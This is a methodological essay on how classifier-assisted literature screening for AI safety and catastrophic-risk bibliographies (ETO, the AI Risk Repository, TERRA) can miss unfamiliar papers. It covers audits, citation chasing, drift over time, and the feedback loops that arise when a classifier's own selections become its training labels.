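The tenth title, from a 2024 journal article on frameworks for "Artificial Intelligence Trust, Risk and Security Management", has a word from every group. If Scopus had indexed the article by 4 April 2024, the classifier ranked it, and either nobody read it or a screener rejected it. A title with so many of the field's usual words would probably have ranked high, so a rejection or late indexing seems more likely than a classifier error.

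Part of the gap also comes from the databases. Fifteen of the 74 documents are reports from bodies such as IBM, the insurer Allianz and the American standards agency NIST, and academic indexes and preprint servers often omit such reports.

Many of the later additions were published too late to appear in the search results. If numbers 44 to 74 are the 31 documents added after the original review, 11 date from 2025, 12 from 2024 (some perhaps from before the search), and only eight from 2023 or earlier. Those eight are the ones worth checking against the unread papers, although several are government reports.

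This does not rule out the classifier as a cause, but there is no evidence that it lost any particular document, and several other causes are more likely for the missing documents whose titles or publishers are known. A keyword search can also freeze a boundary, because the same three groups of terms would miss the same kinds of document every time someone reran the search.

### What a random audit would show

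An audit means reading a random sample of the unread papers to estimate how many relevant ones remain. The AI Risk Repository's team did not do one, so the numbers here are only illustrative.

Suppose the team had read 300 of the 9,343 unread papers at random and found nothing relevant. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides three by the sample size to get an upper limit on the share of relevant papers. Here the limit is 1%, or about 93 papers, and the exact hypergeometric calculation gives 91. If 91 relevant papers remained, the database search would have found only 21 out of 112, a recall of 19%. Nobody would expect recall that low after a ranked search, but a random sample of 300 with no relevant papers could not rule it out on its own.

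Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's formula gives the number of random papers a team must screen to establish a stronger claim. The table assumes that the team had found 21 relevant documents and that none of the random papers was relevant.

| Recall to prove, with 95% confidence | Missed documents to rule out | Random papers to read |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22 or more | about 1,190 |
| 80% | 6 or more | about 3,670 |
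| 90% | 3 or more | about 5,900 |
| 95% | 2 or more | about 7,250 |

To be 95% sure of finding at least one of two remaining relevant documents, someone would have to read 78% of the papers the classifier was meant to let them skip. The recall in the table covers only what the database search retrieved, so even reading all 9,343 papers would give no information about documents the search had missed.

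The team reports that the welfare of AI systems appears in only 3% of the 74 frameworks it collected, or about two documents, and risks from many AI systems interacting in 7%, or about five. Missing two documents could therefore remove a whole subject from the database. An audit of 300 would find at least one of two missed documents only about 6% of the time, compared with about 28% if ten were missed and about 80% if 50 were.

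Audits can therefore reveal a large cluster of overlooked papers, such as the hundreds that may be missing from the review of lie detection, but they will usually miss a new subject with only a few papers. Their advantage over a second model is that they are as likely to sample an unfamiliar paper as a familiar one. A clean audit of moderate size is good evidence that a bibliography has not lost a whole school of thought, provided the search retrieved that school's papers.

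Like measured recall, an audit depends on its readers' idea of the field, and it will find no missed papers if they mark the unfamiliar ones irrelevant. A team could reduce this risk by asking someone from a neighbouring discipline to read part of the sample, and by recording doubtful papers separately instead of labelling them "relevant" or "irrelevant".

The team could also sample some parts of the pile more heavily, such as records from disciplines or publication years that have supplied few relevant papers so far. If it recorded the sampling rate for each part, it could still estimate the total without bias. Heavier sampling would improve the odds of finding a small cluster only if the team had guessed roughly where to look.

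### Citation chasing and expert nomination

The AI Risk Repository's team also used two routes that don't depend on a classifier. In backward citation chasing, reviewers go through the references of every document they have included. In forward chasing, they go through everything that cites those documents. Boetje and van de Schoot recommend both as a check after the four phases of SAFE, and several free programs now collect the references and citing documents automatically.

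Following citations and asking experts can be as productive as screening a ranked list. The repository's team found 21 documents in about 3,800 database records and 22 in about 4,100 records from citations and experts. The comparison favors citations and experts, because the team credits each document to only one route and the experts suggested records they already considered relevant. It still suggests that a team with time to read another 4,000 records may gain more from following citations than from reading further down the ranking.

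Citation chasing can find a paper however unusual its wording. A framework that never mentions "risk" will turn up if it cites an included document or an included document cites it. Forward chasing is especially useful for a living bibliography, because it finds newer papers, including ones that nobody has cited yet.

Citation chasing starts from the documents the team has already accepted, so it misses groups that work on the same problem without citing any of those documents. This may happen between AI safety and AI ethics. Also starting from some documents outside the accepted set, such as a neighbouring field's main survey, would extend the search but require more reading.

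Comparing the routes can also help estimate how many relevant documents both have missed. Boetje and van de Schoot list this among the alternatives to their own procedure. Ecologists use the same method to count animals, marking those they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose a database search finds 30 relevant documents, citation chasing finds 20, and 15 are on both lists. The search has found 15 of the 20 that chasing found, or 75%, so its 30 documents are probably about 75% of the total, which would be 40. The two lists together contain 35, leaving about five unfound.

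The calculation assumes that the routes miss documents independently. Both routes are likely to miss a paper by outsiders that uses unfamiliar words and references, so the true number of missing documents would be higher than the estimate. The method also requires a team to record every route by which it found a document, but the AI Risk Repository's published counts assign each document to one route.

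Expert nomination can find a paper that neither shares the field's vocabulary nor cites its literature, as long as someone has come across it. The repository's team first sent its preliminary list to the included documents' authors and to other experts. It now also takes suggestions through a public form and reviews them twice a year. Authors whose documents were accepted tend to know work like their own, so the form is probably the better route for outsiders, if they know the repository exists.

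Between May 2024 and March 2025, the team received 44 recommendations and accepted 22. From then until December 2025, it received 78 and accepted nine. The acceptance rate fell from 50% to 12%, perhaps because few relevant frameworks were left to find, or because a better-known project attracts more suggestions that don't fit.

Some of the rejections follow from the team's criteria, which exclude documents that deal with only one category of risk. The team added this rule after registering its protocol. The first paper on a new kind of risk will often be about that risk alone, so the risk can't enter the repository until a broader framework mentions it. The rule is reasonable for a collection of frameworks, and the delay comes from people applying a written definition, not from a classifier. Someone thought each of the 91 rejected recommendations belonged in the repository, so they would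 be a good place to look for signs that the definition needs to change.

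## How accuracy falls when an old classifier reads newer papers

Unlike the fixed set of papers a review team screens, a living bibliography takes in new papers every month, so a classifier trained in 2023 may have to score papers from 2026. Drift is change over time in the papers, in their wording, or in what counts as relevant. Some drift does little harm, but some makes an unchanged classifier miss more unfamiliar papers each year.

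### Three kinds of drift

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark built from data that change over time, gives each period *t* its own distribution *P*ₜ over pairs (*x*, *y*). For a relevance classifier, *x* is a paper's text and *y* is its label, 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant.

*P*ₜ(*x* | *y*) changes when relevant papers, irrelevant papers or both no longer look the way they did. This happened on a large scale in AI research. In *Oil & Water?*, a study of how AI has spread through the sciences, Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024) note that mid-twentieth-century AI, which was built on logic and explicit rules, had a vocabulary highly distinct from that of today's neural networks. A classifier trained on the older papers would have found few familiar words in the newer ones.

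The share of relevant papers is *P*ₜ(*y* = 1). Papanikolaou, Tsoumakas and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Online Semantic Indexing of Biomedical Articles*, cite a finding that biochemistry's share of the papers in one large index fell from 14% in 1991 to 4% in 2010. The safety share of machine-learning research has moved the other way, with the rise from 0.3% to 8.3% counted in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*

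The meaning of "relevant" has changed when people would label the same paper differently now than in the past. Yao and colleagues give the example of the phrase "neural network attack", which was at first popular in computer security and gradually became more common in machine learning. In their data, a paper on the limits of deep learning against an adversary has security as its main arXiv category, while a later paper on a method of attack has machine learning.

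A change in the share of relevant papers does not by itself lower a classifier's recall. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of relevant papers and wrongly accepts 1% of irrelevant ones. Among 100,000 papers of which 0.3% are relevant, it selects 240 relevant papers and 997 irrelevant ones, so its precision is 19%. If 8.3% are relevant, it selects 6,640 relevant papers and 917 irrelevant ones, and its precision is 88%. Recall is 80% in both cases. A falling share can still do harm indirectly, because irrelevant papers fill up the list and the team may respond by raising the threshold, which can lower recall. Changes in the papers or in the meaning of "relevant" threaten unfamiliar work more directly.

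### Why a random test hides drift

People usually test a classifier on a random part of their labelled papers and train it on the rest. The two parts then cover the same years, contain about the same share of relevant papers, and have labels from the same people using the same criteria, so the test can't detect any kind of drift. ETO's 80% recall has this limitation, because its validation articles came from the same 2023 collection as its training articles.

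A split by date trains the classifier on papers up to some year and tests it on later ones. It reveals changes in the papers and in the share that are relevant, but it can miss a change in what counts as relevant. Suppose a team in 2026 labels ten years of papers by criteria written in 2016. A classifier trained on the older half could do well on the newer half, but this would show only that it still applies the 2016 definition of the field.

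To detect a change in meaning, someone has to judge papers again by the field's current understanding. The sample should include some old papers, because their text hasn't changed. With new papers alone, it would be hard to tell a change in judgement from a change in wording.

Some collections get fresh judgements as papers arrive. Authors choose an arXiv category when they submit a paper, and for decades medical indexers assigned subject terms to new articles. Tests that split these collections by date measure the combined effect of all three kinds of drift, but can't separate them.

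### How large the losses are

Yao and colleagues trained a small language model to predict a paper's main arXiv category, out of 172, from its title alone. Their dataset had about two million titles.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2016 | Other papers from 2007–2016 | 53.8% |
| 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 45.9% |
| 2007–2016, one year after another | 2017–2022 | 50.3% |
| All years | 2017–2022 | 52.1% |

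The model's accuracy fell by almost 8 percentage points on the newer papers. These papers were not much harder, since a model trained on every year got 52.1% of them right. That figure may be slightly too high, because the training data seem to have included some of the test titles.

The loss seems to have come early. Accuracy was 44.1% in the worst year, less than two points below the six-year average. A steady yearly decline with the same average would have ended at about 40%.

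Training on the papers in order of year, oldest first, recovered more than half of the lost accuracy without any newer labels. This takes almost no extra effort, but it doesn't always work. On hospital records, it reduced the AUC for predicting deaths from 73% to 63%. Most of the specialised methods that Yao and colleagues tried for making models robust to change were no better than ordinary training, and several were much worse on the arXiv titles.

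The 8-point drop is probably near the top of the range for this dataset, because Yao and colleagues tried several split years and kept the one with the largest drop. Part of the drop may also come from categories that arXiv opened after 2016, such as electrical engineering, because the older model had no examples of them. On the other hand, they dated papers by their latest update, so some of the "new" papers were revisions of older ones.

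Classifiers of biomedical papers show a similar decline. For decades, indexers at the US National Library of Medicine tagged each article in MEDLINE, its database of biomedical research, with terms from a controlled vocabulary called MeSH (Medical Subject Headings). Papanikolaou and colleagues trained classifiers to assign these terms using 500,000 articles, then tested them on the next million, divided by date into 20 equal slices. Performance dropped significantly in slices further from the training period.

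Papanikolaou and colleagues also tested whether more training data would help if it was older. In this second experiment, every classifier indexed the same 50,000 articles from late 2013 and early 2014. They scored the classifiers with two versions of F1, one dominated by common terms and one that counts every term equally.

| Training articles go back to | Number of articles | F1, common terms dominate | F1, all terms equal |
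|---|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | 500,000 | 0.594 | 0.513 |
| July 2004 | 1,500,000 | 0.600 | 0.564 |
| August 2001 | 2,000,000 | 0.596 | 0.565 |
| December 1946 | 4,300,000 | 0.586 | 0.560 |

Adding 2.8 million articles from before July 2004 made both scores slightly worse. But the score that counted every term equally kept improving with articles from about three years further back than the other score did, because rare terms need as many examples as possible. A young field resembles a rare term, so a team that drops its oldest papers to keep up with drift could lose more accuracy than it gains.

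A threshold chosen on old papers can also give a different recall on new ones. *Studying the potential impact of automated document classification*, a 2012 study of updates to drug reviews, set a threshold for each of nine topics that gave about 55% recall on the training papers. Recall on the test papers ranged from 13% to 100%. Small test sets may explain part of this spread, but if a bibliography's threshold is chosen for 95% recall at launch, its actual recall could be far from that a few years later.

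### Concepts newer than the labels

Average accuracy over a whole literature is a poor measure of accuracy on its newest ideas, and MEDLINE is the clearest example of what can happen to those ideas. The National Library of Medicine revises MeSH every year to keep up with medicine, and its 2008 revision added 456 terms.

In April 2022 the library finished moving to automated indexing, after a backlog that had peaked at more than 850,000 articles. It first used MTIA, a program that matched words in the title and abstract to MeSH terms and applied hundreds of hand-written rules. In April 2024 it switched to MTIX, a neural network trained on millions of articles that people had indexed. In effect, MTIX makes a relevance decision for each MeSH term.

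National Library of Medicine staff (2024) explained the change at an online question session. On about 32,000 articles, MTIX found 72% of the terms that human indexers had chosen, compared with 49% for MTIA, at similar precision. But MTIX can't learn a new term without many examples of articles indexed with it, and people no longer index enough articles by hand to supply them. The 72% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well MTIX handles recently added terms. The staff planned to assign new terms by word matching and rules, as MTIA largely had, while they looked for other sources of training examples.

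Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, still say that MTIX needs human curation to learn new terms. Curators review about a third of the articles but concentrate on subjects that many people search for, such as clinical trials and genes.

The best available guide to what word matching misses is a study of how MTIA handles terms of all ages. In *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025) had librarians read 711 records from early 2023 that no curator had touched. The librarians judged the indexing adequate in 53% of the records and found a significant concept missing in 43%. For example, MTIA gave no education term to an article about a teaching video on chronic urticaria, a skin condition, but did give it the term "Copper", probably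 because the abstract shortened the name of the condition to CU.

Word matching might do better or worse than this on new terms. It can easily find a new virus with a distinctive name, but a new idea that people express in many ways is harder to find. Giustini and colleagues cite a study in which programs sometimes misapplied the fairly new term "Overdiagnosis". *Automated indexing using NLM's Medical Text Indexer (MTI) compared to human indexing* cites a finding that rare terms are also a problem, and most new terms start out rare.

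A relevance classifier for a whole field has an advantage over MTIX when new ideas appear, because a new idea in AI safety still falls under an existing label. The classifier may accept a paper on that idea because of the other words in it, whereas MTIX has to assign a label for which it had no training examples.

The library's published scores can't show whether MTIX becomes less accurate on newer papers. The National Library of Medicine's *MTIX* (2024) gives an F1 score of 74%, up from 58% for MTIA, on articles from 2017 to 2022. MTIX was trained on articles from 2007 to 2022, so the test included no articles from after the training period. Asked at the question session whether a decline would trigger corrective action, a staff member replied that there was no set threshold because the team didn't expect performance to decline. The library does monitor performance through curators, users'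 reports and test sets. Still, the results from arXiv and from earlier medical indexing make a decline likely, and Giustini and colleagues call for more research on how automated indexing changes over time.

### Living maps of COVID-19 research

In 2020, medical researchers began building living maps of a literature that was only months old. These maps are the closest medical parallel to a bibliography of a young field.

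*Cost-effectiveness of Microsoft Academic Graph with machine learning for automated study identification* describes a team that trained a classifier on records it had screened up to 15 June 2020. The team set the threshold for at least 95% recall, accepting that its map would lose up to 5% of eligible records, and this reduced screening by about 30%. It evaluated the classifier on the next four searches, in effect a test split by date, and began using an updated version on 20 July. *Machine learning reduced workload for the Cochrane COVID-19 Study Register* describes a classifier trained on 59,513 records for the register run by Cochrane, an evidence synthesis organisation. Its threshold was set for a higher recall, 99%, and it reduced screening by 24%.

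Because overall recall combines all topics, the classifier could have missed a small new one entirely and still met both targets. It probably didn't, because papers about COVID-19 nearly always name the disease or the virus, even when their topic is new. A classifier can therefore learn the field's boundary quickly and keep using it for years.

New topics within the field were harder to classify. *Analyzing the vast coronavirus literature with CoronaCentral* describes a system trained on about 3,200 annotated articles to sort papers into 32 topics and eight article types. Its overall recall was 62%. It did poorly on long COVID, the lasting effects of the disease, probably because the test set had extremely few examples, which also makes that score unreliable. A map of COVID-19 research would most likely have included a paper on long COVID, but readers could have had trouble finding it by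 topic.

AI safety and existential risk have no single identifying term like "COVID-19", so the high recall of the COVID-19 classifiers is a poor guide to how well a classifier would find relevant papers by outsiders to these fields.

### Keyword searches go stale too

Keyword searches, an alternative for a team that distrusts classifiers, also become outdated. Aiken and colleagues point out that keyword queries take a lot of time to develop, evaluate and maintain.

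A good list of search terms takes a lot of work, as Duede and colleagues' search for AI papers shows. They started with a few obvious terms, such as "machine learning", and trained a word-embedding model on arXiv's AI papers. For each term, they added the ten terms with the most similar embeddings. AI experts then removed misleading terms and added missing ones, and the team repeated both steps twice. The experts removed "convolutional" because mathematicians use it for other things, and "ML" because it can also mean millilitre.

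Duede and colleagues deliberately fitted the list to AI as people currently understand it, and counted only papers from 1985 onwards. The list was written in 2023, so it will miss AI papers that use words coined later. It would also miss many from the 1960s.

A field's vocabulary can change greatly within a few years. In *Drift Inspector*, Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the contributions from abstracts of papers at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, and grouped similar ones. Parsing, the analysis of sentence structure, was among the contributions of 5.1% of papers in 2020 and 0.1% in 2025. Authors can still mention an old topic as background after research has moved on, so a search for "parsing" could return more and more papers about something else.

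Karimov and colleagues also found that 42% of contributions in 2025 fit no group, up from 31–34% in 2020–2022. They attribute this to the newest ideas having had the least time to catch on. If so, a large part of the newest work in a fast-moving field does not yet resemble much else, which is a problem for any tool that relies on similarity.

A search filter can become less accurate when the way articles are tagged changes, even if the filter and the papers stay the same. Medical reviewers often use a standard filter that removes articles tagged as being about animals but not humans. It worked well while people assigned the tags. *Still a filtering failure?*, a 2026 commentary, cites its authors' earlier finding that the filter wrongly removed human studies indexed automatically by MTIA at nearly seven times the rate of those indexed by people.

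Unlike a classifier, a keyword search can't use the rest of the abstract when it doesn't recognize a term, but it is much quicker to fix because someone only has to add a word. The National Library of Medicine uses word matching for new terms for this reason. A living bibliography could also keep a short list of new terms, revise it every few months, and send any paper that uses one to a human reader, whatever score the classifier gives it.

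### Repairing a classifier, and what it costs

A change in the share of relevant papers is the cheapest kind of drift to correct. If relevant and irrelevant papers still look the way they did, a team can adjust the scores of a well-calibrated classifier without retraining it:

new odds = old odds × (odds of relevance now / odds of relevance in the training data)

Suppose 10% of the training papers were relevant and 30% of new papers are. The correction multiplies each paper's odds of relevance by (0.3/0.7) / (0.1/0.9), or about 3.9, so a score of 0.30 becomes 0.62. The team needs only a random sample of recent papers to estimate the new share. But the correction doesn't change the ranking of papers, so an unfamiliar paper at the bottom stays there.

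Retraining on recently labelled papers is the main fix when the papers themselves have changed. Most of the work is reading papers to label them. Some of these have to be papers the old model would have rejected, or the retrained model will miss the same kinds of relevant papers. Update schedules vary widely. The COVID-19 map team updated its classifier within about five weeks. CSET built its general AI classifier in 2019 and reported an update in 2024, while ETO's change logs record no update to its safety classifier since 2023.

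Tests split by date can help a team decide how often to update its classifier. The team could train a model on papers up to 2021, measure recall on each later year's papers, and see how long the model stays good enough. Yao and colleagues do something similar in a second version of their test, training on papers up to each year in turn and testing on the next six years.

In a young field, small numbers of papers make these tests imprecise. If a field produces 50 relevant papers a year and a classifier finds 40 of them, its true recall could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 72%, a team would need about 210 relevant papers in the test set. The test also keeps the newest labelled papers out of training, where they would be most useful. The team can retrain with them afterwards, but it won't have tested the new model on later papers.

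When a team changes its criteria for relevance, it has to relabel the old papers as well as label new ones, or drop the old papers and lose those examples. If it just adds 300 papers labelled the new way to 2,800 labelled the old way, the model will still learn mostly the old criteria.

Papanikolaou and colleagues cite an average of $9.40 to index one MEDLINE article, so relabelling a million would cost more than $9 million. For a smaller collection, such as ETO's 2,806 articles, one person could do the work in about 47 hours at a minute per abstract. A team can save time by rereading only the papers that a revised definition might affect. If research agendas now count as relevant, it can start with the agendas it rejected.

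Before relabelling everything, a team can check a sample to see whether people's judgements have changed. ETO's baseline is the 75% agreement from 2023. If a new team relabelled another 256 of those papers, its agreement with the original labels would have to fall to about 67% before chance became an unlikely explanation. A real shift could easily be smaller than that overall and still reverse the judgement on a whole category, such as policy papers. The team should therefore compare agreement within each category and keep the old labels next to the new ones to show which papers' labels changed.

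## When a classifier's selections become its next training labels

A team that retrains a classifier needs newly labelled papers, and the easiest ones to label are those the classifier has already selected, because people read them anyway. If the team labels nothing else, the old classifier's selections determine what the new one can learn from. CSER's living bibliography, TERRA, works partly this way. It sends its classifier's selections to volunteers and adds their judgements to the labels, but it also has safeguards that weaken this loop.

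### A search built from a list that ended in 2013

In *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning*, first published in *Futures* in 2020, Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2024) describe how they built TERRA. They began with the Global Challenges Bibliography, the most systematic list they knew of, which covered publications up to 2013. In 2017 they searched Scopus using the bibliography's keywords. When the search missed a listed paper that was in Scopus, they added a keyword that would find it, unless every such keyword was too broad.

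The choice of search terms shaped TERRA before any machine learning took place. The terms include "existential risk", "human extinction", "doomsday" and "global collapse", but not "superintelligence", "nuclear winter" or "polycrisis", a newer word for global crises that make one another worse. CSER says the keywords have been refined over time, but its methods page lists the same terms as the original paper.

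The search partly makes up for this by looking for eight of the phrases in papers' reference lists. A paper on nuclear winter will turn up if it cites a work with "existential risk" in its title. This should help the search find new work that builds on the old. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) grouped documents by their shared references and found a cluster on food security and resilience that began in 2015, after the old list ended. The field's founding texts directly inspired that cluster, so many of its papers probably cite them. A paper by outsiders who use other words and cite other work would never reach the classifier.

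### What 51 assessors agreed on

Under TERRA's inclusion criteria, a risk is catastrophic if it would cause at least about 10 million deaths, and existential if it would cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. To be included, a paper must be explicitly about the possibility, probability, impact or management of such a risk. A paper on the chance that an asteroid kills everyone qualifies, but one on the geological traces of a past impact doesn't.

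Anyone could volunteer as an assessor. By 31 August 2018, 51 people had judged 10,001 of the 12,635 search results, and 2,313 of those had been marked relevant by at least one person. Shackelford and colleagues calculated agreement for the 5,961 papers that had each been judged by two or more people, on a scale where a unanimous verdict scores 100% and an even split scores 50%.

| Papers judged by two or more people | Number | Average agreement |
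|---|---|---|
| At least one person said relevant | 1,722 | 56% |
| Everyone said irrelevant | 4,239 | 100% |
| All | 5,961 | 87% |

The 87% agreement comes mostly from papers that everybody rejected. On papers that at least one person voted to include, agreement was only a little better than an even split, and just 628 papers had two or more votes for relevance.

The bibliography includes every paper that at least one person judged relevant, so a single assessor with an unusual view of the field can get an unfamiliar paper in. The classifier may have learned from stricter labels. Shackelford and colleagues don't explain how they turned conflicting votes into one training label, but their recall figures (95.89%, 75.34% and 50.00%) match finding 140, 110 and 73 of 146 relevant papers. If one vote had been enough, a random fifth of the assessed papers would have contained up to about 460 relevant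 ones.

Agreement also varied by type of risk. It was highest for biotechnology, at 74%, and significantly above average for AI, climate change, natural pandemics and cosmic disasters such as asteroid impacts. It was not significantly different from the average for war or terrorism, ecosystem failure, geological disasters, or system failure, such as the breakdown of the electricity grid. Shackelford and colleagues concluded that some risks may define the field more than others, and warned against marginalising the less distinctive ones. They also suggested that the distinctive risks could be bigger, or that the volunteers could be unrepresentative of the field's researchers.

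A classifier could turn this disagreement into a gap in the bibliography. If half the assessors accept papers on grid failure and half reject them, the network is trained on similar wording with opposite labels and will tend to give such papers middling scores. A high threshold would include the biotechnology papers and exclude the grid ones, though some assessors accepted both. This is untested, because nobody has published TERRA's recall for each type of risk. CSER could calculate it, because assessors tagged papers by type.

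The classifier can't be the only reason that some risks stand out less. Jehn and colleagues, who did not use TERRA's classifier, found no separate cluster for nuclear war, although researchers have studied it for about as long as they have studied climate change.

### The network and its three settings

Shackelford and colleagues dropped papers without abstracts and randomly assigned 80% of the rest to training and 20% to testing. Their neural network takes the first 200 words of an abstract, turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, and outputs a probability that the paper is relevant. They then set three thresholds and applied them to the 2,758 papers that nobody had yet assessed.

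| Setting | Recall | Precision | Unassessed papers selected | Estimated relevant among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 | 305 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 | 233 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 | 122 |

The high-recall setting would save people more than half of the reading but miss about 4% of the relevant papers. The test split was random, like ETO's, so it can't detect drift.

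### From the monthly email back to the training set

In November 2017 CSER began emailing participants a monthly list of recent papers that the network had predicted to be relevant, and asking them to assess the papers. Their judgements join the pool of labelled papers that the team used to train the network. The team retrained the network on 28 August 2018, nine months after the emails began, so the training labels could already have included judgements of emailed papers.

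A system like this has a feedback loop if its decisions determine which new cases enter the training data, according to *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023). By that test, TERRA's emailed labels form a loop, but the labels from its website don't, because the website shows search results in random order.

The random order had more influence than the network in 2018, because people had by then assessed 79% of everything the search had found, and the network could have kept few papers from them. The network's influence on newer papers is harder to judge because CSER's descriptions differ. According to the *Futures* paper, the website draws on the search results in general. According to CSER's own summary, people save time by not searching through papers that the machine has rejected. If rejected papers stay in the random queue,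 someone may eventually read them. Otherwise, among papers published since the emails began, people label only those the network has already selected.

As a second safeguard, CSER adds a paper to its main bibliography only after at least one person has assessed it. The website keeps the network's unassessed predictions in a separate list. Human assessment stops the network from adding irrelevant papers on its own, but it can't recover a relevant paper that the network rejected.

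Shackelford and colleagues asked assessors to skip a paper if they were uncertain about its relevance, and to lean towards including it if they were ambivalent. They reasoned that with these instructions, a lack of expertise would rarely exclude a relevant paper. But skipping may work against unfamiliar papers, because people are more likely to be uncertain about a paper unlike the others, and a skipped paper gives the network no label to learn from.

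### TERRA's present state

It is unclear how much of this still operates. In November 2025 CSER's home page for TERRA still described monthly updates that continued "to today". CSER's published list, *TERRA updates 2019-2021*, posted in May 2023, has 17 updates from July 2019 to January 2021, with 128 papers in all. The concept map on the website uses a snapshot of the bibliography from March 2020. According to a note to the 2024 reprint of the *Futures* paper, CSER continues to maintain and update TERRA, and updates may still go out by email. On its *Contact Us* page, CSER asks people to write in if they want to assess papers or know of a missing one.

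CSER has not published a date for any retraining after August 2018. If there was none, TERRA has the same problem as ETO's safety classifier, an old model classifying new papers, and its selections have not been feeding back into its training.

### One round of retraining

Suppose a search finds 100 relevant papers, 20 of them unfamiliar. The classifier has a recall of 95% on the familiar papers and 30% on the unfamiliar ones, and people read everything it selects and label it correctly. The two recall figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured TERRA's recall on unfamiliar papers.

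| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All relevant papers | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Labelled after selection by the classifier | 76 | 6 | 7% |
| The same, plus a random quarter of the rejects | 77 | 9.5 | 11% |

The classifier rejects four familiar papers and 14 unfamiliar ones. Reading a random quarter of the rejected papers recovers, on average, one familiar paper and 3.5 unfamiliar ones. This raises the unfamiliar share of the new labels from 7% to 11%, still well below 20%.

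The next classifier also learns from the old labels. Suppose the team already had 1,000 relevant papers, 20 of them (2%) unfamiliar. After this round, the unfamiliar share is 2.4% with the classifier's selections alone, 2.7% with the random quarter added, and 3.6% if people read everything. The share rises in all three cases, and the number of old labels limits the increase more than the loop does. The six new unfamiliar examples should also help the next classifier recognise similar papers. A loop of this kind can therefore slow the change in a field's boundary, but it would stop the change only if recall on unfamiliar papers were close to zero.

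A team can make the loop much worse by labeling papers the classifier rejected as irrelevant without reading them. In the example, 14 relevant unfamiliar papers would then become negative examples, compared with six positive ones. TERRA avoids this by training only on papers that people have assessed.

The loop also inflates measured recall. Suppose the team retrains the classifier, its recall on each group stays the same, and the team tests it on a random sample of the 82 new relevant labels. Familiar papers make up 93% of those labels, so measured recall would be about 90%, even though true recall is still 82%.

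### Selective labels

Computer scientists call the underlying difficulty the selective labels problem. A decision-maker learns the outcome of a case only if an earlier decision allowed it to happen. In the standard example, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, a court wants to predict which defendants would commit a crime if released on bail, but it finds out only about those whom judges did release. Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). It arises because doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they choose to test. The same paper cites evidence that testing a medical model only on patients with known outcomes can substantially bias the estimate of how well it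 will work on everyone. The gap between 90% and 82% in the example is an error of the same kind.

Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it has too few of. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that such methods often fail here, even when the data record everything that influenced the decisions. For example, a strict cut-off can leave some kinds of case with no labels, so there is nothing to reweight. They suggest filling some of the gaps with cases that experts consistently decide the same way. This would be risky in a bibliography, because consistent past rejections may be the part of the old boundary that needs another look.

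Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show how far repeated retraining can go wrong. Their proof can be restated in terms of papers. Suppose every paper in a collection is relevant, but only 10% use familiar wording. Familiar wording counts as +1 and unfamiliar wording as −1. The classifier multiplies this value by a single weight, which can be anything from zero to some maximum, and accepts the paper if the result isn't negative.

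With labels for every paper, training sets the weight on familiar wording to zero, because wording doesn't help distinguish relevant papers from irrelevant ones. But if the weight starts above zero, the classifier accepts only papers with familiar wording. People read these papers and find them all relevant, and retraining raises the weight to its maximum. That is as far from the correct value of zero as the model allows, even though the collection never changed.

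Valdrighi and colleagues chose this example to show that the error has no useful upper limit, so the example doesn't indicate how large the error usually is. A real classifier has many weights, and most unfamiliar papers contain some familiar words. The researchers' remedy is to train on the rejected cases too, assuming the worst outcome within a plausible range for each. This limits how far the retrained model can be from one trained on full labels, and the limit tightens as more labels become available. They tested the remedy on simulated lending.

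Courts, doctors and lenders can't easily get the missing labels. A court, for example, can't find out what a jailed defendant would have done on bail. Filling in a bibliography's missing labels mostly takes reading time, since anyone can read a rejected abstract in about a minute.

### Predictive policing

Police forces have used software that uses past crime records to predict where crime will occur, and officers then add the crimes they discover to those records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and an officer goes to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, one more ball of that colour goes into the urn.

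If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols depends on chance and on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. The system never detects that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% and 11%, every patrol eventually goes to the neighbourhood with the 11% rate.

Ensign and colleagues then added crimes that residents reported, which don't depend on where officers go. This reduced the error but didn't remove it. In their Oakland data, one neighbourhood should have received 56.7% of the patrols split between it and another. With only the crimes that officers discovered, it ended up with all of them. If reported crimes have equal weight, their formula gives it about 60%.

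In TERRA, the labels from the random-order website correspond to residents' reports. The policing result suggests that even a moderate number of these labels could prevent the worst outcome, though some error would remain. Ensign and colleagues considered it one of their most important assumptions that reports reflect the true crime rate. The equivalent assumption in TERRA is that volunteers recognise unfamiliar relevant papers.

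Other parts of the policing model fit literature screening poorly. An officer can visit only one neighbourhood a day and so must skip the other. A classifier with a threshold can accept any number of papers, so accepting a familiar one doesn't exclude an unfamiliar one unless the team limits the length of the list. The policing model also uses only counts, whereas a classifier uses the text of the abstract and can accept an unfamiliar paper because of a few shared words. Both differences make familiar papers less likely to take over completely than one neighbourhood is.

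### Recommender systems

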